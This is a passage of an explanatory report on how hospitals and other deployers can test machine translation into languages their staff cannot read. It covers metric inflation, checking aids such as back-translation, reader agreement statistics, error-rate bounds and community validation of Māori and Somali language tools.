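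The usual remedy is to evaluate with a held-out metric, one that played no part in building the system. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) used CometKiwi only to choose translations, then evaluated them with five other metrics and, for English to Japanese, with human raters. But a held-out metric gives limited protection if it resembles the one used for selection, as the rise in xCOMET above illustrates. Pombal and colleagues propose a correction that uses the scores of less affected metrics to estimate what the inflated score should have been. It ranked systems and translations more accurately than existing metrics for most of the language pairs they tested.

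Tuning translation systems to a metric can distort that metric's rankings enough to change competition results. When Lavie and colleagues left out systems that developers had probably tuned to a metric, COMET-22's agreement with human rankings rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF's and GPT-4.1's barely changed. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned entrants that its automatic ranking might favour systems that select translations by score, and that a human ranking would replace it.

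A hospital buying a translation product should ask the vendor which scores it used to train the product or choose its outputs. If the vendor used COMET, a high COMET score in the brochure deserves little weight. The hospital should use a different type of metric and have qualified readers check a sample of the translations.

### What a score can decide

Scores are most useful for narrowing a choice of systems. A hospital could run five systems on several hundred old discharge passages, score their output with different kinds of tools, and pay readers to compare only the best two. Small differences in score mean little. Lavie and colleagues estimate that a system needs a lead of about 3 BLEU points, or 6.1 points out of 100 when GPT-4.1 is the judge, for an 80% chance that human raters would also find a significant difference. The estimate covers 14 language pairs, so a language outside that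 group may need a larger lead.

Deployers can also use scores to decide which texts a reader checks first. In the test on Pali scriptures, a reader who checked only the 20% of passages that back-translation ranked worst would have found two-thirds of the major errors and missed the rest.

A deployer who wants high-scoring passages to skip the reader needs a cut-off based on its own material in the language concerned. Trained metrics tend to give lower scores to low-resource languages as a whole, so a cut-off that works in Spanish may reject good Somali. WMT (2026) added a task in which software must identify translations fit to publish unchanged. The organisers count a translation as error-free if human raters give it at least 85 and mark no errors, and they warn participants not to apply that cut-off to other scores without verifying it.

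Verifying a cut-off takes many labelled passages. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the passages above it contain a critical error, a hospital needs qualified readers to check a random sample of about 300 of them and find no such errors. At the Seattle error rates, finding 300 good sections would require about 320 Spanish sections or about 3,750 Somali sections, even with a perfect scoring tool. The hospital would also have to repeat the work when the vendor changed the translation model.

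A tested cut-off may be good enough for a library's opening hours or a marketplace listing. Consent forms and dosing instructions are different, because even at a 1% error rate across similar texts, a wrong one could harm a patient, and nobody can tell from the scores which texts are wrong. US hospitals cannot rely on a cut-off alone for critical texts, because the section 1557 rule requires human review of them whatever their score.

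## Whether checking aids help people who cannot read the output

A back-translation or a quality score protects recipients only if it leads the deployer to hold back bad translations and release good ones. Researchers have tested this by asking people to decide whether to release translations into a language they do not know, with and without such aids.

Extra effort achieves little without help. In the museum study by Xiao and colleagues, visitors were told after each message whether they had picked the right picture. Those who saw misleading errors were more likely to report comparing the Spanish with the English, but unless their Spanish was good, they still picked the right picture less often than visitors who saw correct translations.

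### Scoring decisions and confidence

A deployer who releases a bad translation while certain that it is fine is in a worse position than one who has doubts and might still ask someone. Two of the main experiments therefore use *confidence-weighted accuracy*, which counts how sure people were as well as whether they were right:

CWA = (1/*n*) × Σ (*sᵢ* × *cᵢ* / 5).

Here *n* is the number of decisions and *cᵢ* is the person's confidence in decision *i*, from 1 to 5. The sign *sᵢ* is +1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one. Scores run from −1 to 1. Suppose that a nurse makes three decisions:

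| Decision | Right? | Confidence | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases a good translation | Yes | 4 | +0.8 |
| Holds a bad translation | Yes | 2 | +0.4 |
| Releases a bad translation | No | 5 | −1.0 |

The points add up to 0.2, so the score is 0.2 / 3, or about 0.07, even though two of the three decisions were right. If the nurse had given the wrong decision a confidence of 1, the score would have been 0.33.

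The measure takes no account of consequences. Holding a harmless leaflet with full confidence costs one point, and so does releasing a wrong dose.

### Physicians and Chinese discharge instructions

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, recruited 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. Nearly a third already used Google Translate for discharge instructions at least monthly.

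The physicians read 28 sentences from real emergency department instructions, each with a Chinese translation by Google Translate. They decided whether to give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese. Then they judged the same sentences again with an aid. 35 physicians got a back-translation, also by Google Translate, and the other 30 got a quality label.

The labels came from a COMET metric that works without a reference translation. The researchers converted each score into one of three statements: the translation's meaning was consistent with the source, it kept most of the meaning, or it kept only some and missed significant parts. Three bilingual physicians had already judged 13 of the 28 translations inadequate and rated the clinical risk of nine as moderate or worse.

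With labels, confidence-weighted accuracy rose from 11.2 to 19.6 (the researchers appear to have multiplied the scores by 100). With back-translations, it rose from 7.9 to 8.6, a difference that chance could easily explain. The scores do not show how much of the gain with labels came from better decisions and how much came from physicians being more confident in decisions that were already right.

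However, the physicians with back-translations did much better on the riskier sentences. The table shows the share of physicians who made the right decision on five of the sentences.

| Content of the sentence | Clinical risk of the translation | Right with back-translation | Right with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume two epilepsy drugs and take a third for a week | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
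| Take two antibiotics on different schedules | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids today | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

The labels were too reassuring. Of the nine riskier translations, two were labeled "consistent" and five, including both high-risk ones, had the middle label. The middle label means that a translation keeps most of the meaning, so a physician who sees it cannot tell whether the missing part is the dose.

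Back-translations exposed such errors but also cast doubt on good translations. Physicians who saw them were better at holding back inadequate translations, while those who saw labels were better at approving adequate ones. One sentence told patients they were in hospital because they had lost consciousness after getting an IV. The back-translation read, "You are in the hospital because you lose consciousness after the vein injection." Chinese verbs have no tense, so the odd English tenses don't necessarily mean the Chinese was wrong, but a physician who knows no Chinese could not be expected to know that.

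The results support using back-translation for dosing instructions, despite its lower overall score, because a needless delay usually does less harm than a wrong dose. But physicians with labels said they would be more confident using their tool in clinical work, averaging 2.6 out of 5, than those with back-translations, who averaged 1.6.

Physicians might be more cautious in practice than they were in the study, because the researchers told them to ignore legal risks and to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient.

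### Four aids for Spanish

Ki and colleagues compared more kinds of help in *Should I Share this Translation?* They recruited 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish and excluded one who failed the attention checks. Each participant read 20 English sentences about COVID-19 with Spanish translations. For each one, they chose between sharing the translation with a Spanish-speaking neighbour and having a bilingual person review it first. They then decided again with one of four aids:

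- a table of questions about the English text, with answers from the source beside answers from a back-translation, and a different colour where the answers did not match
- the back-translation itself, from Google Translate
- a short explanation of the translation's quality by the language model Llama 3 70B
- coloured highlights on the Spanish words that xCOMET had marked as wrong

The researchers had planted errors in many of the translations, and bilingual annotators judged ten of the 20 unfit to share. The researchers gave each aid to 18 people.

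| Aid | Right decisions before the aid | Right decisions with the aid | Good translations approved | Bad translations held | Decisions changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 84.8% | 68.7% | 7.8% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 80.5% | 62.2% | 7.2% |
| Explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 70.9% | 68.1% | 13.3% |
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 75.3% | 54.6% | 10.0% |

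Before seeing any aid, participants would have shared 49% of the bad translations, about the same as if they had decided by coin toss. With the best aid, they would still have shared 31%, and about one in four of their decisions was wrong.

The table's lead over back-translation was not statistically significant, and the group using the table had started ahead. Back-translation produced a slightly larger improvement, 11.3 percentage points compared with 10.6 for the table. A ward that has only a translation app may therefore lose little by not having the table.

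Participants rated the explanations 4.39 out of 5 for helpfulness, the same as the table and the back-translation. But the explanations caused the most over-reliance, measured as the share of decisions that people changed from right to wrong. In 31 of those 48 changes, people held a good translation. In the other 17, they released a bad one, about as many as with back-translation or highlights (16 each). The explanations helped people hold bad translations about as well as the table did, so their main drawback was extra work for bilingual reviewers.

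Highlights produced no significant improvement. They marked words the participants could not read, and one participant called them "useless" because they did not show what those words meant.

Explanations and the table may help less in practice than these results suggest, because the errors were planted and software tends to miss real errors more often. But Llama 3 is an old model, and a current one might explain errors better.

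### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Back-translation barely changed the physicians' overall score, but in the Spanish experiment it roughly doubled the score of the participants who used it, from 0.19 to 0.39. Quality estimation, by contrast, helped when shown as labels for Chinese but did not significantly improve decisions when shown as highlights on Spanish.

Differences in the material explain much of this. The physicians judged real machine translations of sentences chosen partly for their complexity, so even an adequate Chinese translation could turn into strange English when translated back. The Spanish texts were human translations into which the researchers had introduced errors. The good ones were untouched or had only small flaws, so they were likely to produce clean English when translated back, and people had less reason to reject them.

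The aids also differed in what they showed. Physicians saw an English label rating the whole sentence, whereas participants given highlights saw a Spanish word marked and had to work out what was wrong with it. A hospital that buys quality estimation software should therefore check what its staff will see as well as how accurate the scores are.

In both experiments, people with back-translations held back more bad translations than people with quality estimation did. Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining the two aids, but neither experiment tested this.

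### More confidence without better translations

A checking aid can reassure people without improving the result. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (2021), Zouhar, Novák and colleagues had people write English messages, for instance to book a hotel room, for translation into Czech or Estonian. Seeing the output translated back into English made the writers much more confident in it but did not improve the translations.

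This does not contradict the Spanish results, because the tasks were different. A person can use a back-translation to recognise a bad message without knowing how to reword the English to get a good translation. But Deng and colleagues point to evidence that extra information can raise trust simply by being there, even when it suggests that the system may be wrong.

Asking staff whether an aid makes them feel safer is therefore a poor way to choose one. A hospital can instead give staff translations that qualified readers have already judged good or bad, and count how many of each the staff release.

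### Showing a second translation

Deployers can also compare translations from two systems. Martindale and Carpuat tested this in *Improving MT-enabled Triage Performance with Multiple MT Outputs* (2025) with 26 US intelligence analysts who knew little or no Persian. The analysts read English translations of comments on Iranian news sites and decided which were relevant enough to send to a human translator. Some saw one neural translation of each comment, and others saw two, from systems with different training data.

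Giving analysts a second translation multiplied their odds of judging relevance correctly by 2.26. An analyst who would be right 75% of the time with one translation would be right about 87% of the time with two. Adding a clumsy word-for-word translation as a third would lower that to about 84%.

Seeing two neural translations also made analysts more confident. Their confidence was at least partly justified, because confident analysts were more often right. But the second translation did not significantly improve their judgments of whether a comment was for or against its subject. Martindale and Carpuat warn against using the method for tasks that require more understanding than sorting documents does.

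The experiment may exaggerate the benefit because the researchers chose the comments so that each task included at least two with a misleading first translation and a usable second one. If both systems made the same mistake, readers would get no warning.

The analysts could also read the output, but a nurse who cannot read Somali would have to translate two Somali versions back into English to compare them. Martindale and Carpuat did not test that arrangement, and any discrepancy between the two English texts could come from any of the four translations, two into Somali and two back into English.

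### Learning from experience

People who use a system every day might learn where it fails, but this seems to require some knowledge of the source language. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026), 45 people received English translations of French recordings and chose which sentences to send to a professional translator. A program then answered a question from the resulting text. Participants gained points when the answer was right, earned less for each sentence they sent, and lost points if they missed an error that led to a wrong answer.

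Over 16 passages, people with intermediate or fluent French became better at choosing the right sentences to send to translators, but the 13 people with only basic French did not. Those 13 tended to send more sentences to avoid penalties, which is sensible when someone cannot tell which sentence is wrong but uses up translators' time.

Some participants also saw highlights on likely errors in the English. The highlights raised accuracy, but people relied on them too much and learned less about the system's weaknesses. They were better than a real deployer could expect, because the software that produced them had a correct English version of the recording. A French transcript of the speech did more to help people learn about the system's weaknesses, but it would be little use to someone who reads no French. Each group had only 15 people.

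### Weaker languages

Neither of the main experiments tested a language that machines translate badly, but their results can give a rough idea of what to expect. The next table shows what would happen if staff checked Spanish and Somali sections as accurately as Ki and colleagues' participants judged Spanish sentences. It covers 1,000 machine-translated sections in each language, with clinically impactful errors in 7% of the Spanish sections and 92% of the Somali ones, the rates found at Seattle Children's Hospital.

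| Language and aid | Faulty sections released | Sound sections held | Share of released sections that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, no aid | 34 | 248 | 5% |
| Spanish, question-and-answer table | 22 | 141 | 3% |
| Somali, no aid | 452 | 21 | 89% |
| Somali, question-and-answer table | 288 | 12 | 81% |

In Spanish, the aid would let through fewer errors and create less needless work. In Somali, it would stop more of the faulty sections, but four out of five of the sections released would still be faulty, which no hospital could accept.

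The Somali figures are probably too favourable, because all four aids would get worse along with the translation system. English speakers can also guess some Spanish words that resemble English ones. The participants rated their own Spanish at 1.83 out of 5 on average, so many could recognise at least a few words, but they would recognise far fewer in Somali.

The Spanish figures may be optimistic for a different reason. About half of the translations in both experiments were bad, so people had good reason to stay alert. A nurse who sees only one faulty Spanish section in 14 may start approving sections out of habit.

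There is a little evidence that people become more cautious when translations are poor. In *Ouvia* (2026), a study of speech translation, participants rated how usable translations were before and after seeing information about their quality. The Hindi group lowered its ratings by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, and one US group by 0.19. The Hindi group's drop was probably larger because its translations were worse. However, people can lower their rating of a system without recognising which of its sentences are wrong.

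Unless they are told, users may not know that quality differs between languages. Deng and colleagues warn that people may trust a system just as much after switching to a language it handles worse. One of the 20 clinicians they interviewed, a family doctor, described using Google Translate "out of sheer desperation", often for rarer languages, when it was six in the morning and no interpreter had come on the line after 15 minutes.

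## Testing with qualified readers and the language community

A hospital with no Somali speakers on its staff can find out how well a system translates into Somali if it hires people who read the language. Its own staff can choose the texts, decide what counts as a failure and measure the readers' reliability without knowing Somali. The Seattle study by Martos and colleagues is a good model, though a hospital should change a few things.

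### Drawing the material

The test should use texts the hospital has issued, with their abbreviations and typing errors. Martos and colleagues used instructions of at least 75 words and left out pre-filled parts such as contact details. They worked through the files in order and skipped repeated diagnoses, which widened the range of texts but under-represented common templates. A hospital that wants to know how often its patients would get a faulty translation should instead draw texts at random from the past year. It can also test a set of risky passages, such as doses and warnings, and report those results separately.

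Sampling a little text from many documents is better than sampling a lot from a few. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) found that scores for translation systems became more accurate when readers rated only three consecutive sentences per document and covered more documents. Readers still need the context, so the Seattle team showed them the complete English instructions beside each section. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018) argued that readers should judge whole documents too. Only a reader who sees the whole sheet will notice if a drug has one name at the top and another at the bottom.

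Extra readings of the same text do not make a sample larger, so 148 sections read twice are still a sample of 148. *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2019) criticised a well-known claim of human-level translation for using the number of ratings as its sample size, although people had rated few distinct sentences.

### Hiding which translation is which

To benchmark the machine's error rate, the hospital should mix the machine translations with professional translations of the same texts and not tell the readers which are which. In Seattle, the same person scored both versions of a text, so a strict reader was equally strict with both, but never scored one right after the other. Wu and colleagues also hid the purpose of the study from their readers.

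### Writing the severity scale

A scale needs examples, because "serious" means different things to different people. In Seattle, one translation replaced "limping" with an unintelligible word in a list of reasons to phone the cardiologist. That error scored 3, for delaying care. Translating "lethargy" as "excessive sleeping" scored 4, for an unclear effect. Leaving out "on-call" before a doctor's phone number scored 5, for no effect.

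Some scales rate translations by how much of the meaning they preserve rather than by how much harm their errors could cause. CLEAR Global's *Evaluation and continuous improvement of machine translation*, part of a playbook from a nonprofit that works on language access in humanitarian crises, offers a five-point scale for linguists. A translation gets a 3 if it conveys most of the meaning but has some wrong details or an awkward style. A sheet with one wrong dose could therefore get the same score as one that is awkward but safe. This matters less when linguists correct the text before release, as in the case the playbook discusses, but a hospital that plans to release uncorrected text needs a scale based on harm.

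Readers should also mark the faulty words and correct them, since the Heidelberg radiologists agreed far more on corrections than on scores. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) describe a simple method in which readers mark each error as minor or major and then score the passage from 0 to 100. Readers use a special tag for omissions, because missing text leaves no words to mark.

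A translator can explain what has changed but may not know whether the change is dangerous, so doctors should decide the doubtful cases, as they did in Seattle. The doctors need only an explanation in English.

### Two readers for every section

The number of errors found in a test depends heavily on who does the marking. When Kocmi and colleagues gave the same English-to-German translations to two groups, one marked 0.45 errors per passage and the other 1.00. Two other groups, using a more detailed method, marked 0.53 and 3.37.

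In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators reviewed lists of errors that their colleagues had found in news translations. They deleted between a fifth and a quarter of the listed errors and added new entries equal to 55% of the original list for English to German and 59% for Chinese to English. The Seattle readers trained together on six sets of instructions, but then each scored about half of the sections alone. A hospital should have both readers check everything.

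The second reader should finish marking errors before seeing the first reader's list. Riley and colleagues added false error marks to some lists to test whether reviewers would remove them. Reviewers left an average of 13% of the false marks unchanged for Chinese to English translation and 25% for English to German, and one reviewer left 79%.

Suppose that two readers independently check 100 sections, none of which contains more than one critical error:

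| | Second reader marks an error | Second reader marks none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader marks an error | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| First reader marks none | 2 | 86 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 94 sections, which sounds better than it is, because most sections are clean and agreement on those is easy. If the readers had marked 12 and 10 sections at random, they would still have agreed on about 80%:

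0.12 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.90 = 0.804.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

(0.94 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) = 0.69.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the readers agree no more often than expected by chance. If kappa is low, the scale may need clearer examples, or one reader may be unsuitable.

The readers then go through the six sections on which they differ. Voting is a poor way to settle these, because one reader may be able to point to an error, such as a missing "not", that two others overlooked. *TukaBench* (2026), a safety test for chatbots in African languages, took the majority view of three native speakers on whether a chatbot had refused a harmful request, which is reasonable when an answer is ambiguous.

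### Estimating what both readers missed

The table can also give an estimate of how many errors neither reader saw. The first reader found 8 of the 10 errors that the second found, or 80%. If that reader found 80% of all the errors, and found 12, there are 12 / 0.8 = 15 in total. The general formula is

total = (errors found by the first × errors found by the second) / errors found by both.

If one reader finds 12 errors and another finds 10, and 8 of these are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Together the readers have found 14 different errors, so about one remains. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations.

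*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* lists four assumptions behind the formula, and each can fail in a translation test. One is that the two searches are independent, which fails if the readers talk to each other. Another is that staff match the findings correctly, counting two marks on one sentence as the same error only when both readers found the same error. A third is that the text stays the same between readings, which fails if someone corrects it after the first.

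The remaining assumption, that every error is equally easy to find, is almost never true of translations. Suppose the 100 sections also contained ten mistranslated heart terms that neither reader knew. The formula would still give 15, although the true number would be 25. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) cautions against this assumption, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that the estimated total is too low when items found by one source are more likely to be found by the other.

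The estimate is also uncertain because the numbers are small. If the readers had seven errors in common instead of eight, the estimate would be 17, with two unseen. With nine in common, it would be 13, with almost none unseen. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) says a suitable estimate needs at least four inspectors, which few hospitals could find for Somali. Two readers whose findings overlap little are clearly missing a lot, but a large overlap is weaker evidence that they have found most of the errors, because both may miss the same kinds.

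### Planting errors to measure a reader

The hospital can measure how well a reader finds errors more directly by planting them, because it then knows how many there are. A reader who finds 16 out of 20 has a sensitivity of 80%, but with only 20 errors the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 56% to 94%.

Readers miss more errors than one might expect. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), every 100 passages included 12 altered translations as checks, and readers also saw the original version of each. They rated the altered version worse in about two-thirds of these checks.

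Staff can plant errors without knowing any Somali by altering the English. For example, they can take a translation that readers have already confirmed and change "48 hours" to "24 hours" in the English beside it. Adding a sentence to the English creates what looks like an omission in the Somali, and deleting one creates what looks like a hallucination. The Somali text stays correct, so a patient who was sent it by mistake would not receive a planted error. This method cannot imitate mistakes that depend on Somali itself, such as a word with an unfortunate second meaning, so a translator has to write those.

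Planted errors should be as subtle as real ones. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* used translations with most of their words shuffled, which catches people who are not reading at all but is weak evidence of whether they would notice a changed dose. Even well-made planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the test may overestimate the share of real errors a reader would catch.

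Software can handle much of the administration. *Pearmut* (2026) presents a tool that shows readers the translations, gives them practice items and records whether they pass hidden checks. In a trial, researchers set up and completed a mock evaluation in 7 to 21 minutes.

### What a clean result shows

If the true rate of critical errors is *p*, the probability of finding none in *n* randomly chosen sections is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible is the one at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

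(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the *rule of three*, the hospital can be 95% confident after 148 clean sections that the rate is below about 2%. It needs 300 clean sections to lower that limit to 1%.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30 in medical trials, and advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. In a translation test, thoroughness corresponds to the readers' sensitivity, *s*, which is the share of errors they find. Adjusted for the errors they miss, the limit becomes 3/(*n* × *s*).

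| Sections with no critical error found | Upper limit if readers find every error | Upper limit if readers find 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 7.5% |
| 148 | 2% | 2.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.25% |
| 375 | 0.8% | 1% |

The rule also works only if the sections are independent. Seattle's 148 sections came from 34 documents, and errors cluster within documents. If every section had been clean, it would have been more cautious to count them as 34 clean documents, which would show only that fewer than about 9% of documents contain an error. The result also applies only to the version of the system that the hospital tested.

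Reviewers can detect a bad system from far fewer sections. If 41% of sections had errors, as with machine-translated Vietnamese in Seattle, the chance that ten random sections would all be error-free is about 0.5%. A hospital can therefore have ten or twenty sections reviewed first and pay for the rest of the 300 only if those are good.

### Setting the pass mark beforehand

Staff should write down the pass mark before anyone reads a translation, because it is tempting to decide that an error is minor once the hospital has paid for the system. Martos and colleagues agreed with their language staff in advance that the machine could score up to 0.2 points below the professionals on the five-point scale. They calculated that they needed 148 sections to detect a difference of that size.

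Requiring no critical errors in 300 sections is simple, but it rejects many good systems. A system with a true critical error rate of 1% would pass only 5% of the time, as intended, but one with a rate of 0.2% would pass only about 55% of the time. Allowing one error in 474 sections would still pass the 1% system only 5% of the time, and would pass the better system about 75% of the time. The hospital has to choose between these rules in advance, because if it read another 174 sections after finding one error in the first 300, the 1% system would have more than a 5% chance of passing.

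The pass mark also depends on how the hospital defines a critical error. Seattle's professional translators made clinically impactful errors in 7% to 20% of sections, so they would have failed a rule that allowed no errors, even those that would only delay care. A hospital could instead allow no errors that would directly harm a patient, and require the machine to do about as well as the professionals on the rest. If the professional translations also contain directly harmful errors, they need a second check too.

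### Who counts as a qualified reader

Dialect matters as well as language. After a reviewer objected to the Spanish word used for "concussion", Carreras Tartak and colleagues suggested telling the model the patient's nationality or dialect. A hospital should recruit readers who know the varieties its patients speak. A hospital that serves families from several regions may need readers from more than one of them.

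Fluent speakers without medical training can judge clarity better than accuracy. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) had native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam rate chatbots' answers to health questions. The raters said they were confident judging clarity and relevance but found it hard to assess accuracy. Native speakers also struggled to translate real patients' questions, such as "Which vaccines are given along with Penta?", because they did not know the medical terms.

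Readers should not work for the vendor or hope to. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), a plan for testing AI in two varieties of Oshiwambo, a language of Namibia and Angola, acknowledges a milder conflict of interest, since its raters will come from about 40 volunteers who already support the project. Translators may be biased against the system if they expect it to take their work. Hiding the source of each translation helps reduce both biases, as does paying readers the same whether the system passes or fails.

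The hospital cannot directly judge a reader's Somali. Certificates help, but the hospital can get better evidence by planting errors for the reader to find and having a second reader check the same text, because these checks test how well the reader does this particular task.

### When few people can read the language

For some languages, even finding two readers is difficult. *AFRICAPTION* (2025), a collection of image captions in African languages, received 102 ratings from Yoruba speakers but only two from Ewe speakers. Kocmi and colleagues note that the need for trained experts can make detailed evaluation impossible in low-resource languages.

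One solution is to ask less of each person. In one German test, translators and bilingual speakers with no training in the detailed method agreed with specialists on which of two translation systems was better 94.9% of the time. However, ranking systems is easier than finding every dangerous sentence. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* similarly plans to use five to ten ordinary speakers per item instead of one or two academics. It will use 50 items per dialect, which is enough to reveal common failures but not to show that critical errors are rare.

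A hospital with only one qualified reader can have that person read everything twice. When Riley and colleagues asked translators to review their own lists of errors, the translators marked more errors, equal to 30% to 41% of the number they had marked the first time. A second reading won't help with words the reader doesn't know, so planted errors matter even more with only one reader.

People who speak the language but cannot read English can help too. They read the Somali sheet, or hear it read aloud, and an interpreter asks them questions that staff have written from the English. If nobody can say how long the patient must not drive, the driving ban is probably missing or unclear. Invented advice such as "with food" may go unnoticed unless staff also ask people to retell the whole sheet.

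Hospitals that serve the same languages could also share readers and results. Martos and colleagues recommend sharing professionally translated documents and paying the translators fairly. Ortega and Church (2023), in their guide to creating and deploying low-resource translation systems, advise companies to keep people involved and to limit a system to a narrow subject. They require at least one annotator who is well versed in the language. A hospital that cannot find one has no basis for releasing machine-translated medical instructions and should use an interpreter.

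### Community validation

Qualified readers can establish that a translation is faithful, but they cannot decide for other people whether a clinic should send them machine-translated letters, or what a company may do with recordings of their language. *Community validation* means that the product is tested and approved by people who use the language and have the power to reject or change it. Deaf organisations make similar demands about signed video.

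Ortega and Church tell companies to ask first whether the community is interested in the system, and warn that it may reject the system outright. CLEAR Global's *Language technology for humanitarian action* (2024) recommends giving speakers a say in what developers build with their language data, and identifying where the technology is unsuitable or unwanted. For example, Somali families might welcome machine-translated appointment reminders but want a person to explain a cancer diagnosis.

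Hamna and colleagues involved community groups early in deciding what to test. They interviewed five Indian health organisations about what people ask and what a good answer looks like. Fifteen paid native speakers then wrote 810 questions, many of which would not appear in a medical exam. One question was whether wearing jeans at night makes women less likely to have children. Another was what to do when older women at home say to breastfeed immediately after birth but hospital doctors prevent it.

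Native speakers then rated three models' answers. Two AI judges' ratings correlated with theirs at only about 0.13, compared with 0.40 between the two judges. People marked answers down for missing information and subtle errors that the AI judges tended to overlook. The study tested chatbot answers rather than translations, but it is further evidence against replacing speakers with AI judges. People also criticised the answers more freely once they understood that they were not being evaluated themselves, which is useful to know when training readers.

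**Who is paid.** Hamna and colleagues paid the speakers 10 rupees for each question they wrote or adapted and 20 for each evaluation, but did not pay the organisations they interviewed. For *AfriSyCo* (2026), a test of chatbots in six African languages, two sets of unpaid native speakers checked the wording of the prompts in each language.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built a speech recogniser from recordings that speakers had agreed to share. According to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*, the archive holds around 1,000 hours of speech, and contributors keep ownership of their recordings. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026), a repost of an IEEE Spectrum article, reports that the recogniser is 92% accurate for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English. If those figures measure word accuracy, the recogniser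 still gets about one Māori word in 12 wrong, so its transcripts need checking even though the community owns the data.

Te Hiku Media releases its work under a *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship) licence, which permits use of the data only for the benefit of Māori and forbids uses such as surveillance. The licence also covers partnerships with outside organisations, according to ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications.

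Te Taka Keegan and Kingsley Eng at the University of Waikato built a synthetic voice for the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect of Māori from less than eight hours of recordings of one speaker, Ngaringi Katipa. They paid Katipa from a Google grant that came with no conditions. A professional evaluator assessed the voice during development, and 68 fluent speakers tried to tell it from Katipa's real voice. The speakers were right 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

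That test measured how natural the voice sounds. The voice's word error rate of 6.78% is better evidence about whether it says the right words. A natural-sounding voice can still say the wrong word, because vowel length alone separates the Māori words for "cake" (*keke*), "armpit" (*kēkē*) and "to creak" (*kekē*).

In February, Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led ‘sovereign AI’* (2026) described the voice as close to public release. By May, the researchers had finished it but were not releasing it publicly, even though it had done well in its tests. Keegan was discussing its future with the three *iwi* (tribes) to which Katipa belongs, and said that the iwi, rather than the university, should be its guardians.

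A hospital could give a similar power to local organisations by agreeing in writing that they can suspend a template or a whole system. The agreement should also promise patients human translation or an interpreter during a suspension, because the organisations will hesitate to suspend machine translation if that leaves families with only English.

### Objections and replies

**Cost.** Testing costs money in every language, and the languages with the fewest patients often need testing most. But the sums can be modest. In *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022), professional translators charged $18 to $20 an hour and rated about 50 sentences in that time. If medical translators charge $60 an hour and check 20 sections in that time, two readers who each check 300 machine-translated sections and 300 professional ones would take 60 hours in total and cost $3,600, not counting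 the professional translations. A hospital would have to repeat much of this whenever the vendor changed the model, so it has good reason to share the cost with others.

Consultation can delay information that patients need now. Hamna and colleagues completed their project between June and August 2025, and found that organisations with little time to spare could still manage a few hour-long sessions. A hospital can hold such sessions before it buys a system and approve common templates in advance, so that staff don't need to consult anyone on the evening a patient goes home. An outside partner may also suspend its work. CLEAR Global's programme in northeast Nigeria began in 2017 but has been on standby since June 2025, according to the organisation's *Shuwa Arabic voice dataset* page.

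Asking speakers of marginalised languages to fix a company's product for free is hard to defend when the company profits from it. Some people volunteer because they want their language to have good tools, but relying on them also distorts the test, since people who dislike the project stay away. Hamna and colleagues plan to pay organisations as the work grows. Hospitals already pay translators, and can pay community groups for their time too.

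**Who speaks for a community.** No person or organisation can speak for everyone who uses a language. A Somali association may consist mostly of people who speak standard Somali, while some families from southern Somalia speak Maay, which is very different. Ownership is just as hard to settle. Under ordinary intellectual property law, the Waikato voice belongs to Katipa, but Keegan says that from a Māori perspective it belongs to the collective. A hospital can reduce the problem by consulting several groups, as well as patients who belong to none, and publishing a list of those it consulted. The organisations that Hamna and colleagues interviewed said that their views were no substitute for hearing from users.

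**Disagreement between speakers.** One of those organisations wanted answers to be reassuring, even if slightly optimistic, while another wanted complete facts with references. Health workers preferred short answers, and patients and carers preferred longer ones. Calculating kappa won't settle these differences, because people can want different things without anyone being wrong. The hospital can offer two versions or choose one and explain why. But if readers disagree about whether a sheet tells the patient to stop or keep taking the blue tablets, they have to go back to the text until they agree.

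## Sign language produced and read by machines

Signed video is harder to check than text in a language the deployer cannot read. Hospital staff who cannot read Somali can still file a Somali discharge sheet, check its numerals and email it to a translator. No sign language has a widely used written form, so signed output exists only as movement, and most of the people who buy it for hospitals, stations and websites are hearing and do not sign.

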